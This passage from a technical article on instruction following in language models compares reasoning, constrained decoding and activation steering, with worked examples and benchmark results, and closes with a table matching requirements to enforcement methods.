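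Much of the loss on exact form came from changes in answer length. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about 2 points. There was almost no correlation between how closely the reasoning discussed a planning constraint and whether the answer met it (r ≈ 0.02), which suggests that models often state a rule correctly in their reasoning and then fail to follow it.

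Training probably also matters. Most of Li and colleagues' models reasoned only because the prompt told them to. In their comparison, models trained to reason scored slightly lower on IFEval than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.4 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.9 for DeepSeek-R1. Senthil Kumar also cites a 2025 study by Tianhao Wu and colleagues in which training models to write out thoughts before answering improved their instruction following in general.

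Newer models may also reason better, but this can't be the whole explanation. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B lost 1.3 points on IFEval but gained almost 10 points in Zheng and colleagues' tests on prompts whose instructions agreed with each other, so the effect depends on the task even for a single model. Reasoning can make a model more or less likely to follow a rule, but it can't guarantee that the model will follow it.

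### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding can rule out some violations. For a possible next token w and the text so far x,

p_new(w | x) = p(w | x) / Z(x) if w is allowed, and 0 otherwise

where Z(x) is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Hewitt and colleagues' hand-written rules made some tokens more or less likely, whereas this makes some impossible.

Suppose a program uses a model to check whether a hotel review recommends the hotel, and accepts only {"recommended": "yes"} or {"recommended": "no"}. At first, the only allowed token is the opening brace, so the model has to produce it even if "The" has a higher probability. The rest of the text is also fixed until the label, which can be "yes" or "no". The next table shows the label step, with invented probabilities and each word treated as one token.

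| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.24 | yes | 0.40 |
| no | 0.36 | yes | 0.60 |
| mostly | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| all others | 0.10 | no | 0 |

The probabilities of the allowed tokens add up to 0.60, and dividing each by 0.60 gives the last column. A response that finishes before its token limit will be valid JSON with one of the two labels, but the label may be wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes this danger as "wrong answer, valid schema". If "mostly" would have led to "mostly yes", answers meaning yes had a total probability of 0.54 before the constraint, which has made "no" the more likely output.

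Checking one token at a time can also distort the choice between longer answers. Suppose the permitted answers are "yes" and "not stated". The model starts with "yes" 30% of the time and with "not" 60% of the time, but it usually continues "not" with "recommended", and with "stated" only 5% of the time. Without the constraint, it would produce "yes" ten times as often as "not stated" (0.30 against 0.03). Under the constraint, it starts with "not" 67% of the time and then has to write "stated". *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods for matching the model's own proportions among complete valid answers. These methods approximate the proportions because computing them exactly is impractical.

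A constraint can also encode facts about the task. If a problem asks for the last letters of four names, the software can require exactly four letters. This excludes many wrong answers but still allows 456,976 strings in lower case alone. Restricting tokens cannot make a statement true, a joke funny or a message tactful. A valid label is also weak evidence that the model used the instruction, since T0's scores rose sharply when software restricted it to the permitted labels.

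### What constrained decoding costs

Researchers disagree about whether enforcing a format makes answers worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that it can't under certain conditions. If Z₁ to Z_T are the totals of allowed probability at each step of the correct answer, then

P_new(correct answer) = P(correct answer) / (Z₁ × … × Z_T)

The totals are never greater than one, so dividing by them can't make the correct answer less likely. In the example with "yes" and "not stated", both answers become more likely, and only invalid answers lose probability.

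The proof assumes that the constraint permits the correct answer and that any reasoning before the answer stays the same. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, so "mostly yes" fails even though a person would understand it. When the format also covers the reasoning, as when a model must reason inside a JSON field, the constraint can change the reasoning and the guarantee no longer applies.

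Nguyen and colleagues turned the decoding constraint on or off while keeping the prompt and expected format the same. Models consistently did as well or better with the constraint. When Qwen3.5-9B extracted the answer to the last-letters task from finished reasoning, the constraint raised its accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9%. The largest gains, up to 17.4 points, came from constraints that used facts about the task, such as the number of letters.

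Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open models, three reasoning tests and four formats, asking lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcement lowered it by a further 1.6. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer when a response broke the format, so their scoring is more lenient toward invalid responses than Nguyen and colleagues' scoring. This may partly explain why enforcement looks worse in their results.

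*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite, that enforcing JSON lowered accuracy more than asking for it did. Asking changed accuracy only slightly and improved it for two of three models, while enforcement lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The effect of enforcement varied even more between models in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026). A weak model that never produced a correct result in plain JSON reached 75% with enforcement, but Hermes-4-405B's first-attempt accuracy fell from 92.5% to 35.0%.

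Implementations and schemas differ between these studies, so a developer can't assume that a result for one model will hold for another model, or even for another format. In Lee and colleagues' tests, asking GPT-5.4-nano for JSON lowered its maths accuracy by 0.5 points compared with free text, and asking for XML lowered it by 2.7 points. When they also enforced the format, accuracy was 2.2 points higher than with free text for JSON and 59.4 points lower for XML. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did at least as well as with free text, both without enforcement and with JSON enforced.

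Format requirements usually harm answers less when the model writes the answer first and formats it afterwards. Requiring LaTeX, a markup language for documents, lowered Qwen3-32B's writing quality by 6.8 points, but by only 0.5 when the model wrote freely and then reformatted the text. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar method, in which a free draft guides the constrained response. For a model with one billion parameters, this method raised the share of school maths answers that were both correct and valid from 15.24% to 39.0%. The second step takes extra computation and can still copy a wrong answer from the first.

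### Steering

Steering tries to make the model itself more inclined to follow a rule. In its simplest form, a researcher takes the average difference between a layer's activations with and without an instruction, as Sun and colleagues did for IFEval constraints, and adds it to later activations:

h_new = h + α × v

Here h is the current activation (also called the hidden state), v is that average difference, and α sets the strength. If an activation had only two numbers, with averages of (2.0, 0.5) with the instruction and (1.2, 0.9) without it, v would be (0.8, −0.4). With α = 2, an activation of (1.0, 1.0) would become (2.6, 0.2). Stolfo and colleagues proposed this method for instruction following in 2024. It resembles the patching experiments on instruction vectors, but its purpose is to control the output rather than to find where the model stores the task.

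#### SAIF

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, built the vector from smaller parts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of tens of thousands. For each instruction, they made 800 pairs of prompts with and without it and gave each feature the score

score = (pairs in which the feature is active only with the instruction) / (all pairs)

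They then added the 15 highest-scoring features to the activation, each at its average strength in prompts that contained the instruction. They took the features from six wordings in four languages, because a vector from a single wording hardly worked when they rephrased the instruction. This suggests that such a vector doesn't automatically capture an instruction's meaning.

Steering made Gemma and Llama models translate, summarise or include a keyword when the prompt contained no instruction. He et al. report that outputs fully complied more than 30% of the time, although the rate for French translation with the smaller Gemma model was about 25%. Many other outputs complied only in part, including one that introduced the text as a French translation but gave it in English.

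Steering with a single feature that responded to words about French and translation never succeeded. Steering with fewer than five features achieved almost nothing, and using 30 worked less well than using 15. Steering worked best in the last layer. It had about half the effect one layer earlier, and in the three layers before that it mostly produced repetitive or irrelevant text. The last layer comes just before the choice of the next token, so the features may partly make words associated with French more likely without starting the process of translation. That would explain the partial successes, but He and colleagues didn't test it.

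#### RealControlBench

In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared steering with ordinary prompting. They took vectors from 1,014 questions with and without an instruction, then applied them to new questions that contained no instruction. The five constraints were to write in lower case, use one sentence, avoid commas, end with a question, and end with "Hope this helps!" A response counted as a success only if it met the constraint and gave an adequate answer. The table shows average success rates in percent.

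| Model | Neither | Instruction in the prompt | Best steering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2 | 95.6 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 90.9 | 28.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5 | 89.9 | 34.0 |

No steering method produced the fixed closing phrase, while writing in lower case was easier. This is probably because a constant vector pushes every token in the same direction. That suits a rule that applies throughout the response, but a closing phrase has to appear once, in the right place and in exact words.

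Steering had side effects on other tasks. The steering method that shortened Llama's reasoning most, by 22.8%, also cut its accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%, while a prompt shortened the reasoning by 29.6% and left accuracy at 47.2%. On tool use, one steering method made Qwen choose the right first action slightly more often than prompting did (42.0% against 40.5%), but Qwen completed the following tool call less often (16.3% against 24.5%). On tasks with several turns of tool use, the best steering methods beat prompting by less than three points, and scores were low. Steering also beat prompting on a set of competition maths problems, where the best method gave Qwen an accuracy of 84.3%, compared with 79.3% with a prompt and 81.4% with neither.

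Cai and colleagues tested steering as a replacement for the instruction, so their results don't show how much it would add to a prompt that already states the rule. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) uses steering to strengthen the effect of a written instruction. It adjusts the strength at every step, because steering too strongly makes the text worse.

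Other studies also found that steering has side effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), any steering method that achieved more of the intended effect than prompting also caused more side effects on the default measure, and side effects generally grew with steering strength. Side effects can also be hard to guess. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others. Steering one behaviour could strengthen a second, even when steering the second weakened the first. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of these effects, although a forecasting method did much better.

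### Matching requirements to methods

Only enforcement from outside the model can rule out violations of a requirement. The table also lists methods that make compliance more likely.

| Requirement | Best available means | Can it rule out a violation? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| permitted labels, valid JSON, data types | constrained decoding | yes, if the response finishes | the label or value may be wrong |
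| banned characters or words | constrained decoding | yes, if the software blocks every spelling | the text may become awkward or express the same idea in other words |
| exact counts or a fixed ending | constrained decoding, or a program that rejects failures | yes, if a program can count the units | the text may stop abruptly, or no attempt may pass |
| a plan that covers the whole response | reasoning, followed by a check | only the parts that a program can check | the model may state the plan and not carry it out |
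| order of tool calls | software that blocks calls made out of order | yes | the model may ignore what the tools return |
| priority between conflicting instructions | training, reasoning and an explicit ranking | no | the model may follow the wrong instruction |
| tone, audience or persona | a clear prompt and a reviewer | no | reviewers may disagree |
| truth | checking against reliable sources | no | the sources or the check may be wrong |
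| what the user intended | asking the user | no | the user may not have thought of every condition |

None of the three methods guarantees that an output is true, has the right tone, matches the user's intent or gives the right priority to each instruction. Software can enforce part of such a requirement if someone first expresses it as a rule about form. For example, it can enforce a rule that every claim in a report has a citation, but not that the cited source supports the claim.
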